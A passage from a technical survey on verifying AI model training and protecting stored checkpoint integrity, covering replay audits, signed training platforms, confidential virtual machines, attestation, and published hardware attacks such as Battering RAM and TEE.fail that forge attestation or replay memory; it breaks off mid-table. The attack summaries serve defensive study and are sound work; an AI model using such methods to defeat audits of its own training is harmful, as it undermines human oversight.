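An outsider who replays the training steps doesn't need a trusted program on the developer's machine. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client who pays a company to fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the client's data. The company might skip steps to save money.

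The developer first commits to hashes of its records and regular checkpoints. The auditor then picks training steps at random, restores the nearest checkpoint before each one and repeats the training up to that step. This requires access to the data and the training states, which a developer may refuse to show an outsider.

If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of finding a bad one is 5% when one step is bad and 41% when ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by sampling more heavily where the reported losses or weight changes looked unusual. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut the audit time needed for the same chance of detection by 49% and 67%. In a test where none of the skipped updates looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. In separate runs on a larger model, only one of 15 skipped updates looked unusual,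 compared with nine of 15 altered learning rates. The company also records the losses and weight changes that guide the sampling, so it can smooth them.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object to any sampling because a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step exactly. Many volunteers can each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

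Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results diverge. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and controlled other sources of variation so that ordinary processors and graphics cards produce identical bits.

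*OVIG* (2026) accepts small numerical differences between machines because exact replay is hard to combine with heavily optimised training. This tolerance makes audits easier to run, but it could also let a small deliberate change pass the audit.

### A training platform as the observer

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids replay by having a neutral platform do the training. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that lists them with the settings and the software environment. Anyone can later check a file against this record.

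Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and larger files would take longer to hash.

The training record is trustworthy only if the platform controls every step between the inputs and the outputs, so developers can't run their own code. The prototype supports only a few fixed kinds of training in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which rules out frontier research. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that shielded hardware could later allow custom code.

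| System | Who checks the training | Steps repeated | Who sees the data | Largest model trained or audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | a program on the developer's machine | 1% | the developer can keep it private | 2.02 billion parameters |
| ReplayAudit | the client or its auditor | a random sample | the auditor | 7 billion parameters |
| OPEN-1B | volunteers | all, if enough people take part | everyone | 1.61 billion parameters |
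| AIBoMGen | the training platform | none | the platform | small test models |

With AIBoMGen, everyone has to trust the platform's operator and its single signing key. If a cloud company ran the platform, it would control the stored files and also sign the evidence about them. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform instead. That would make the operator more independent, but a frontier developer would have to hand its data and methods to a public body.

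### False and missing entries

A log can prove that nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the root, but not that the entry was true when the developer wrote it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant "could insert garbage", and Xia and colleagues write that sealing a record "does not make submitted telemetry truthful".

Replay can expose a misreported loss or a skipped step, but not a false description of the data. A developer might label a dataset "licensed books" when it contains pirated ones. The replay uses the same bytes and produces the same weights, so every check passes. Someone has to inspect the data itself to catch the false label, and even inspection may miss poisoned examples that look ordinary.

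Omissions are harder to detect. If a developer trains the model further after the log ends, the auditor can catch this by hashing the released weights, which won't match the final entry. Checking for undeclared training before the log begins depends on how the run started. If it started from random numbers, the auditor can generate the same numbers and confirm the starting point. If it started from an existing model, the auditor also needs a record of that model's training, which the log doesn't contain. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the initial weights and assume that the developer can't hide much in them without the verifier noticing.

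A developer could also train several models and keep a log for only one. The record of that run may be true and complete, yet it wouldn't reveal that the others had failed a safety test. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the developer's processors.

All these checks end with an outsider comparing the record with the weights. People who use a closed model over the internet never receive the weights, so they can't tell whether the model they are using is the one in the log. Liu and Sharma's system covers models whose weights the verifier can obtain. For closed models, a regulator or auditor would need access to the developer's servers, and everyone else would have to trust the findings.

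## Can a rented machine keep the root hash safe?

A check on stored data is only as reliable as the machine that runs it. PAC keeps the current root hash in the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and FastVer keeps its running hashes in an enclave. On a third-party cloud, the company that owns the storage usually owns that machine too. A provider that can change the root, or the code that compares it with the data, can pass off an old block as current. Live checking therefore works only if the customer can protect a hash of a few dozen bytes on a computer the provider owns.

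### What a confidential virtual machine protects

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the hypervisor never receives. It also encrypts the virtual machine's register contents whenever control returns to the hypervisor.

Encryption alone would leave memory as open to replay as an encrypted disk, because the hypervisor could copy an encrypted page and restore it later. Earlier versions of AMD's SEV had this weakness. SEV-SNP adds a table with one entry for each 4 KiB page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, its address in that machine's memory, and whether the machine has accepted it.

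Suppose the root hash R is on page X, and the hypervisor copies the encrypted page. The virtual machine later replaces R with R′, and the hypervisor tries to bring R back in one of two ways:

- It writes the old copy to page X. The processor looks up the table, finds that X belongs to the virtual machine and blocks the write.
- It puts the old copy on another page, Y, and redirects the virtual machine there. To do this it must assign Y to the virtual machine, and the processor then marks Y as not yet accepted. The virtual machine gets an error when it next reads the address. Because it had already accepted that address, it can tell that somebody swapped the page, and it should shut down.

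The table stops software from overwriting or moving the page, but it contains no digest of the page's contents, so it can't reveal a change that somebody makes to the memory without going through the processor.

This protection doesn't cover disks or networks, so the virtual machine needs a hash tree for its storage. The host can also stop the virtual machine at any time. The customer still has to trust AMD's chips, firmware and keys, as well as the software inside the virtual machine.

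### How the customer sends the root to the right machine

Before handing over a disk key or a root hash, the customer needs evidence that the machine at the other end really is a confidential virtual machine running the expected software. Attestation provides it. Sommer and colleagues describe an exchange that works roughly like this:

1. The provider starts the virtual machine, and a separate security processor on the chip hashes its initial contents.
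2. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys and requests a report. The report contains the hash of the initial contents and a digest of the new public key. The security processor signs it with a key that AMD has certified for that chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the software they meant to run.
4. The customer encrypts the disk key and the current root with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt them.

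In the storage system CVM-Store, the exchange takes about 188 milliseconds. The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a way to forge these reports on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor and extracted the secret seed it uses to derive its signing keys. With the seed, an attacker can sign a report for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access to the chip.

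A cloud operator has this control. On a Milan processor, a dishonest operator could present an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one, and the customer would send it the disk key and the root hash. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, so customers can reduce the risk by insisting on later chips.

### Remembering the newest root after a restart

A restart erases the machine's memory, so the newest root must also be stored elsewhere. In papers on SGX, "sealing" often means encrypting data with a key that the processor gives only to a particular program. This protects the root from alteration, but the provider can save yesterday's encrypted root and return it today. PAC's sealing also binds the root to a counter, which makes an old root detectable.

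Sommer and colleagues point out that confidential virtual machines have no hardware counter of their own. SGX counters take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wear out within days. Angel, Basu and colleagues add in *Nimble* that reinstalling the supporting software often resets the counters. Each counter also belongs to one machine, so if that machine fails, the program can't restart on another.

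Nimble replaces the hardware counter with small programs called endorsers, which run in shielded memory on several machines. Each endorser stores the newest entry in each customer's ledger and has no command for reverting to an earlier one. When a virtual machine restarts, it sends the endorsers a new random number. They sign the newest entry together with that number, so the provider can't reuse an old reply, which would contain a different number. The virtual machine accepts the entry if a majority of the endorsers have signed it. If the provider returns a disk that matches R, the signed entry shows that the current root is R′.

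A crash can leave an untampered disk one step ahead of the ledger. In Nimble, the program signs its new state together with the next position number, and stores the signed state before updating the ledger. After a crash, the program verifies its own signature and adds the missing entry. The machine can therefore distinguish an interrupted update from an attack, which PAC can't do.

| Where the count is kept | Time per update | Main drawback |
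|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counter | 60–250 ms | wears out, and belongs to one machine |
| Nimble, with its ledger in memory | under 3.2 ms for 90% of requests | this storage isn't replicated, so it can't survive a failure |
| Nimble, with its ledger in Microsoft's Azure Table storage | typically 30–40 ms, sometimes up to 2 seconds | slow for programs that flush often |
| CVM-Store's counter service | adjustable from 1 to 281 ms | a crash can undo everything since the last update |

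A training run needs only one update per checkpoint, so even two seconds would hardly matter. The bigger problem is that all of Nimble's endorsers run on the provider's machines. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks, arguing that customers who use shielded memory in the cloud have already accepted that risk. Their tests with replacement endorsers used groups of three, so an attacker would have to subvert two. But a provider that could forge attestation reports might not need to tamper with the real endorsers, because Nimble lets it replace endorsers whenever it wants, and forged reports could make imitations look genuine.

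A ledger that only moves forward also makes it harder for operators to restore an earlier state. A training run can still load an old checkpoint under the current root, but restoring old software and settings along with the data is harder. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), earlier systems treated every rollback as an attack, even when operators were recovering from corruption or a bad configuration. The paper's framework, Rebound, blocks rollbacks unless the customer's policy authorises them.

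### The hash tree that SGX gave up

Early SGX processors protected their memory with a hash tree. They kept the top of the tree on the chip and the rest in ordinary memory, so they could detect replayed data even if an attacker had physical access to the memory.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the server versions dropped the tree. Each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel wanted to go from 512 MB to 1 TB, a 2,048-fold increase. That would have taken four more levels. Fetching the tree's digests and counters was already using up memory bandwidth and slowing programs, and a larger tree would also have taken up more of the memory that cloud companies sell.

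Server SGX encrypts memory without a tree. To stop software from reaching protected memory through a second address, the processor uses a spare bit beside each piece of data to record whether a protected program wrote it. Firmware also checks at startup that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. In their comparison, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version no longer protects integrity or prevents replay against hardware attacks. Angel and colleagues report the same trade-off in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines and in Amazon's equivalent, Nitro.

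A hash tree for a rented disk therefore usually keeps its root in memory that has no hash tree. Intel faced the same choice with memory that Burke and colleagues face with disks, and it gave up detecting physical replay to gain speed and capacity.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of memory, each using a small device fitted between the processor and the memory. All three exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted data until the key changes. An old encrypted copy therefore still decrypts correctly, and somebody watching the memory can recognise when a value recurs at the same address.

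Battering RAM, a device developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the most direct threat to a root hash. KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs only limited access to a server's motherboard. The device behaves normally during the startup checks, then redirects protected addresses, which the researchers say allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). It works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

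In the example above, such a device could restore the old contents of page X without a write by the processor, and the ownership table would record no change. The virtual machine would then compare a replayed block with R instead of R′ and accept it. An attacker would still have to find the right page and choose the right moment.

WireTap only reads memory, but its developers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used it to extract SGX's attestation keys. They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with these keys can pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware.

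TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it was fully trusted. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without any protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

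The researchers also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends the protection to the graphics processors that train and run AI models. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another, so the second computer passed attestation while running its workload unprotected. A developer who relied on that attestation could send the root hash and the key to the model's weights to a machine that never performs the integrity check.

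Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors. AMD had introduced a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the traffic from a device attached to the memory bus.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Systems | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | limited access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | changing and replaying protected memory |
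| WireTap | physical access to the memory | Intel SGX with DDR4 | extracting attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | extracting Intel attestation keys and a program's keys on AMD |
| Shen and Qin's attack | control of the host's software and firmware | first-generation SEV-SNP | forging attestation reports |

An attacker who can only read memory learns the root hash but can't replace it, so a tree of plain digests would still detect altered data. A tree built on AES-GCM MACs, like PAC's, is less safe once the encryption key leaks, because someone with the key can alter a block and then adjust 16 bytes of it so that the MAC stays the same. The altered block would then pass the check against the correct root.

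Estimates of how long the TEE.fail attack takes differ. An article quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15. Either would fit into a routine repair. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

### Physical access and the cloud company

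Intel and AMD replied that these products were never meant to protect against physical attacks. Intel (2025) pointed to its 2021 paper and said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to this position after the attack on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. A software update couldn't fix the encryption in existing processors.

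Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer server processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. If this mode works like a MAC on a disk block, it would catch altered memory but still accept an old value returned with its old MAC.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers did document the limit, but the objection is fair on behalf of customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting their cloud company. Asad and colleagues point out that customers distrust the hypervisor's operator but trust the physical host, although the two are usually the same company.

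Supporters of confidential computing answer that cloud data centres are hard to get into. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from tampering with a customer's machine. That argument assumes a fair chance that the tampering would be discovered, but according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace. The university says the motherboard could be reached through maintenance staff or government surveillance. A technician may care little about the company's reputation, and a company under a secret government order may have no choice.

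The data-centre argument is stronger when the suspect is someone other than the cloud company. *Attestable Audit* (2026) considers an auditor who has to check a developer's private files without seeing them. It recommends that neither side host the machine and suggests a cloud company as the neutral party. A regulator who wants to verify a training log could use this arrangement, because the developer can't open the cloud company's servers. The arrangement gives less assurance when the cloud company has invested in the developer, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have in Anthropic.

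How well a confidential virtual machine protects the root hash depends on the attacker. If the firmware has no serious flaw, it is a strong defence against another customer who has gained extra privileges or an administrator working remotely, but it is a weak defence against an employee who can open the server. The customer has little protection against the cloud company as a whole beyond the company's interest in not being caught.

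### Certifying who owns the machine

An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can forge reports for a computer anywhere. One defence is to prove that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the customer checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A forged report from a computer outside the organisation fails this check because the stolen key belongs to a processor that the organisation never certified.

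In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke the certificate of a machine it sells or suspects, without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly on Intel processors. *Proof of Cloud* uses a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence.

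These checks prevent an outsider from impersonating a cloud company. They don't protect against the company's own staff, because Sakurai assumes that nobody with bad intentions can physically reach the certified machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes a little further. It keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, run by several independent organisations. Members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. An inspection shows where the machine was on that day but can't rule out a later visit by a technician.

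### Two genuine copies of the same program

A provider can sometimes show users different data without forging anything, by running two copies of the program that holds the root hash. Both copies are genuine, so they pass attestation, and both start from the same saved state. The provider sends some users to one copy and the rest to the other.

Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 published designs in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) and found that 14, about 20%, were open to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against showing users different versions. The other three used a counter to prevent rollback but were still vulnerable. A counter can reveal that a saved state is old, but two copies that start from the newest state both pass this test.

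Databases did worst, with nine of 14 designs vulnerable. None of the seven machine-learning designs was vulnerable, mostly because the attack didn't apply to them. The study relied on the designs' documentation rather than on attacks against running systems. Its findings also depend on SGX giving every copy of a program on one machine the same encryption key.

A confidential virtual machine that receives its keys from the customer is easier to protect, because the customer can refuse to send them to a second copy. Nimble offers another safeguard if the program checks its ledger at every update. Each new entry must include its position in the ledger, so if two copies try to write entry 8, only one succeeds, and the other's failure shows that it is out of date. A program that checks the ledger only at startup would not detect the conflict.

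### One checkpoint from thousands of machines

A large training run has many machines that each write part of the same checkpoint. PAC's tree belongs to one virtual machine, and no published test of the disk-checking systems covers thousands of writers. The files don't change after the save, so the machines could share a root without updating a common tree for every block:

1. Each machine hashes its own file while writing it, then sends the digest and the step number to a coordinator.
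2. The coordinator waits for all the digests, arranges them in a fixed order and computes one root.
3. It registers the root in a ledger such as Nimble's. Until then, the previous checkpoint remains the current one.
4. When the run resumes, each machine gets the registered root and checks its file against it.

With 4,000 files, the coordinator receives only 128 KB of digests. Like a signed manifest, the single root also prevents the provider from mixing files from different saves.

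Angel and colleagues ran the closest available test. They changed about 1,700 lines of the Hadoop Distributed File System, which spreads files over many machines, so that it registers its state with Nimble after every 100 operations. Some basic operations, such as creating a file, became two to three times slower, but most complete data-processing jobs took about as long as before. An attacker could still undo the last few tens of milliseconds of changes. The test used one machine for the file directory and one for the data, so it shows that the method works with a distributed file system but not how it would perform with thousands of machines writing at once.

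Every machine also has to report its own file correctly. Suppose each of 4,000 machines has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a device like Battering RAM. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%. The shared root would record whatever that machine submitted. Better storage checks alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a compromised machine could also falsify its part of the training.

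### Keeping the root on the customer's own premises

The customer can avoid relying on the provider's counters and endorsers by keeping the newest root hash in their own office. Angel and colleagues similarly suggest that customers prepare for disasters by regularly copying the newest ledger entries to a place they trust. At 32 bytes each, the root hashes of all 1,800 or so checkpoints from the K2 Team's largest run would fit in 58 KB.

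Keeping the root hash at the customer's office is impractical for a busy database, which would have to wait for a reply from the office at every flush. Finished weights and checkpoints change rarely enough that the delay hardly matters. The office must be reachable whenever a cloud machine restarts, so the customer needs a reliable backup of the hash, which is a very small file.

A safe root still doesn't guarantee that the data is compared with it correctly. The customer can keep the cloud provider out of the check by downloading all the data and checking it on its own machine. Otherwise, a cloud machine that the provider may control has to do the comparison, which puts the root back in rented memory while the program runs.

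Finished weights are easier to protect against replay than a working disk. The customer can build the manifest's digest into the virtual machine's software image, so the attestation report covers it and the machine's memory never contains an older root for an attacker to replay. With a working disk, the machine constantly replaces the root, which creates old ones. Somebody with physical access might still interfere with the checking program, or with the weights after the check, but would gain nothing by replaying the root.

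### What would settle the question

Researchers could test how exposed the root hash is today by running a system like PAC on a server with a Battering RAM device and trying to make the system accept an old disk block. If the attack worked, it would refute the assumption that memory is protected against anyone who can open the server. A failed attack would be harder to interpret, but it might show that finding the right page at the right moment takes more skill than replaying memory in general.

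A processor that could detect physical replay attacks across all its memory, and do so fast enough for cloud companies, would largely answer the objection. Chuang and colleagues call for research on memory encryption that could do this at scale. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for such a processor, because Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks.

Customers could also divide the trust among companies. Angel and colleagues spread Nimble's endorsers over separate data centres of one provider. If three competing companies each ran one endorser, the storage provider would need a competitor's help to bring back an old root. Researchers could measure how much delay this adds and whether the service stays available when one company has an outage. The machine that reads the data would still need protection from its own host, so customers would want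 outside auditors to check who opens the servers and what they install.

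## What checking costs for terabyte files that are written once

PAC postpones hash-tree updates because they take longer than the disk writes they protect. A machine that writes a model file once has no tree to keep updating and only needs to hash the file. How much time this adds depends on whether the hash function is as fast as the storage, and on whether the machine has to read the file a second time to hash it.

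### Hashing during the download

In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, the engineer Georgii Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to a download. A rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory downloaded files of 2, 14 and 140 GB from an object store on the same machine. These are the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Kliukovkin timed a plain download, a download that hashed the data with SHA-256 as it arrived, and a download followed by a separate hashing pass. The table gives the median times.

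| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

For the 140 GB file, hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, while the separate pass added 53%.

The slow disk, which could transfer at most 125 MiB/s, explains most of both results. The large download averaged only about half that speed, probably because the object store was reading from the same disk, so the processor had plenty of time to hash. The separate pass ran at 118 MB/s, close to the disk's limit, because the file was too big to stay in memory and the server had to read it all again. The 14 GB file did fit in memory, and its separate pass took only 13 seconds, which implies that one core can hash a little over 1 GB/s.

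Hashing may slow downloads from faster storage. The 2 GB file downloaded at about 1.4 GB/s, faster than one core can hash, and hashing during the download added 0.9 seconds, or 64%. Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from this file because the download times varied by more than the time hashing added. But the slowdown is about what a 1 GB/s hashing limit would cause, and large training clusters load data faster than that.

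A customer who distrusts the cloud company has to hash the file later than this test did, while the model server reads it into protected memory. This doesn't require an extra pass over the file either.

### Keeping up with faster storage

*Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five large training runs at ByteDance. Each machine loaded between 351 GB and 1.1 TB of checkpoint data when a run started, at 1.2 to 10.6 GB/s. In the 504-GPU cluster of *From Detection to Recovery*, 60 machines together read an average of 151 GB/s after a restart, or about 2.5 GB/s each. Nebius' *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results* reports 7.14 GiB/s for one machine reading a checkpoint from the company's cloud object storage.

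| Setting | Read speed per machine | Cores needed for SHA-256 at 1.05 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kliukovkin's 140 GB download | 0.06 GB/s | less than a tenth of one |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 2.5 GB/s | 2 to 3 |
| Nebius's object storage | 7.7 GB/s | 7 to 8 |
| ByteDance's five runs | 1.2–10.6 GB/s | 1 to 10 |

Hashing at these speeds therefore takes noticeable processor time, but only a small part of what a server with dozens of cores can provide. A machine can't split the SHA-256 digest of a single file across cores, because each step needs the result of the previous one. But it can hash different files on different cores, and large models and checkpoints consist of many files. For one very large file, the publisher can list a digest for each block instead.

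BLAKE3, a newer hash function, avoids the limit by arranging the data within each file as a tree, so several cores can share the work. Its designers report several gigabytes a second on one server core. Switching to it would save processor time, but publishers and users would have to agree on the new function.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, present the cost as more serious, writing that a CPU can need "several minutes" to check a 100 GB model. At the speed implied by Kliukovkin's test, one core would need about 95 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

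"Several minutes" would be right for a processor without SHA-256 instructions, or for a check that has to wait for the disk. Rereading 100 GB from Kliukovkin's disk would take 14 minutes, although eight cores could finish the hashing in about 12 seconds. The two papers are compatible because Spoczynski and Melara describe a separate check on a CPU, while Kliukovkin finds that a server can avoid one.

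### Hashing on the GPU

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing models on the GPU. This would be faster and more secure. If the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker might change them on the way.

Their software computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests on Intel GPUs, combines them in a hash tree and connects to PyTorch. According to the paper, this all works on existing hardware. Hardware evidence that nobody tampered with the check itself depended on TDX Connect, an Intel feature that extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices such as GPUs and was still upcoming in 2025. Nvidia already sells GPUs with a similar feature, though the TEE.fail researchers got around its attestation.

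Spoczynski and Melara expect GPUs to cut the time to hash 100 GB from minutes to seconds, and they mention less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They base this on GPU memory bandwidth, up to 3 TB/s, rather than on measured hashing speeds. The estimate can apply only to weights already on the GPU. They put the connection between CPU and GPU at 32 GB/s, so 100 GB takes at least three seconds to arrive. They also count about 64 operations for each 64-byte block of SHA-256, but 64 is the number of rounds, and each round takes a few dozen operations. Arithmetic may therefore limit the speed before memory does.

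Their sample PyTorch code also leaves a gap between checking the file and using it. It reads the file once to hash it on the GPU, then opens it again to load the model.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes model weights on the GPU, where the model will use them. Each GPU thread hashes an 8 KiB block, and the GPU then combines the digests in a tree. In tests on five models of up to 8.6 GB, SHA-256 ran up to 52 times as fast on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, as on a CPU. SHA-3 ran up to 269 times as fast on a workstation GPU. The gain was larger for SHA-3 because CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256.

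These ratios exaggerate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU software hashed each model sequentially. Using all 64 of the test machine's cores would have closed much of the gap. The absolute speeds matter more here. The CPU needed up to 26 seconds for the largest model, presumably with SHA-3, the slowest of the tested functions in software. A 269-fold speedup reduces this to about 0.1 seconds, or nearly 90 GB/s. If SHA-256 ran at about 1 GB/s on the CPU, the A100 reached roughly 50 GB/s. Both estimates are well above the loading speed of any machine in the table.

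A model of 8.6 GB is far smaller than a frontier checkpoint, but each GPU in a cluster holds only a share of the checkpoint. In *From Detection to Recovery*, this share was 2 to 3 GB, within the range that Gan and Ghodsi tested. Their best version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for the largest model. A simpler version first gathered all the layers in one place, so it needed room for a second copy of the model.

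Hashing on the GPU covers only the weights, so the CPU still has to check the configuration, the tokenizer and the computation graph. The hash at the top of the tree also differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the publisher has to compute it with the block size and layout that the GPU check uses. Gan and Ghodsi designed their system for direct transfers from storage to GPU memory, which CPU hashing would interrupt, but in their tests the data still passed through CPU memory.

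### How much checkpoint data there is to hash

In *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, Lockwood analysed 931 production training jobs on 22 clusters that use storage from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. The models had 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters, and a checkpoint took up roughly 14 bytes per parameter. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) attributes most of this to the optimizer state.

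The table compares these jobs with two groups of training runs and a forecast. SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, expects a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have 50 to 60 failures a day. The cluster would have to save a checkpoint every 30 to 40 seconds to spend 97.5% of its time on useful training.

| Training runs | Checkpoint size | Time between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery*, main phase | 1.3 TB | 2.2 hours |
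| Chen and colleagues, five runs | 1–10 TB | 28 minutes to 2 hours |
| Lockwood, 931 jobs | 14 bytes per parameter | 10 minutes (median) |
| SNIA's forecast for 100,000 GPUs | not given | 30–40 seconds |

Lockwood calculates the write speed a job needs as

minimum write speed = checkpoint size / (interval × overlap)

The overlap, the share of the interval between checkpoints that the cluster spends writing to shared storage, had a median of about 10%. At that median, a job that saves 1 TB every ten minutes has 60 seconds for each write and needs 17 GB/s. Sixteen cores across the whole cluster could hash the data at that speed. If the hashing can take the full ten minutes, two cores are enough.

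A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would have checkpoints of about 39 TB by the same rule. Hashing one every ten minutes would occupy about 62 cores, or 620 if the hashing had to finish during the write. With a checkpoint every 35 seconds, as in SNIA's forecast, hashing would need about 1,100 cores. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per machine has 12,500 machines, so this is about a tenth of a core per machine.

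Storage systems can write faster than most jobs require. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints and found that even trillion-parameter models typically need well below 1 TB/s. Techzine reports 877.52 GiB/s for the best checkpoint write in the latest round of MLPerf Storage, an industry benchmark. According to StorageReview, vendors run these tests and the benchmark's organisers audit them. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports nearly 1 TB/s on a supercomputer, enough to save a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds. Hashing at either speed would take roughly 900 cores for the few seconds the write lasts.

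Hashing is even easier for an individual machine, which writes only its part of the checkpoint. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, a machine saved between 1.4 and 14 GB at a time, and each save took between 26 and 129 seconds. One core can hash 14 GB in about 13 seconds, and the run with saves of that size made one about every 48 minutes.

Checkpoint software has also cut much of the time that training spends waiting for storage. It copies the model's state into the machine's own memory or onto a local disk, and the GPUs resume training while the machine sends the copy to shared storage. *DataStates-LLM* notes that the state doesn't change during part of each training step, so even the first copy can overlap with computation. The machine can hash the copy while sending it. Training has to wait only if the hashing hasn't finished when the next checkpoint arrives.

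Loading a checkpoint leaves less room for delay, because the GPUs can't start until it is in place. Machines in these runs also loaded far more data than they saved, since many of them need copies of the same parts. The machines that loaded the most read 1.1 TB in 107 seconds, which one core would take about 18 minutes to hash. To keep up, each of these machines would have to spread the hashing over about ten cores or use its GPUs. Lockwood describes a less demanding arrangement, in which a few machines read one copy from storage and pass it to the others. Only those few would have to check it against the root, provided the others can trust them and the network between them.

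### Building a tree for one tebibyte

A list of digests is enough for a file that a program reads from beginning to end, but a customer may still want a hash tree for a checkpoint on an untrusted virtual disk. The following figures are extrapolated from the times Burke and colleagues measured for single blocks. Nobody has timed these operations on a real checkpoint of this size.

One TiB has 2^28 blocks of 4 KiB. If a machine writes them one at a time and updates the tree after each, at 25 microseconds per update, the updates take

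2^28 × 25 microseconds ≈ 6,700 seconds, or 1.9 hours

on one thread. This limits the machine to about 164 MB/s. Verifying the same blocks at 2 microseconds each takes about 9 minutes, as long as the digests it needs are usually in the cache. That is likely when a program reads in order, because neighbouring blocks share most of their path to the root.

Most of the 1.9 hours is repeated work. With 2^28 blocks, each update recomputes 28 levels of digests, but the next block's update replaces nearly all of them. A machine that waits until it has the whole file can compute each digest once. A binary tree with n blocks at the bottom has n − 1 nodes above them, so the machine needs about two hashes per block, one for the block and one for a node above it. On an encrypted disk, the block's MAC replaces the block's hash.

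The next table also includes a tree with 4 MiB blocks. The table's times for the tree use the 0.93 microseconds per level from Burke and colleagues' earlier paper.

| Work for 1 TiB on one thread | Nodes computed above the blocks | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
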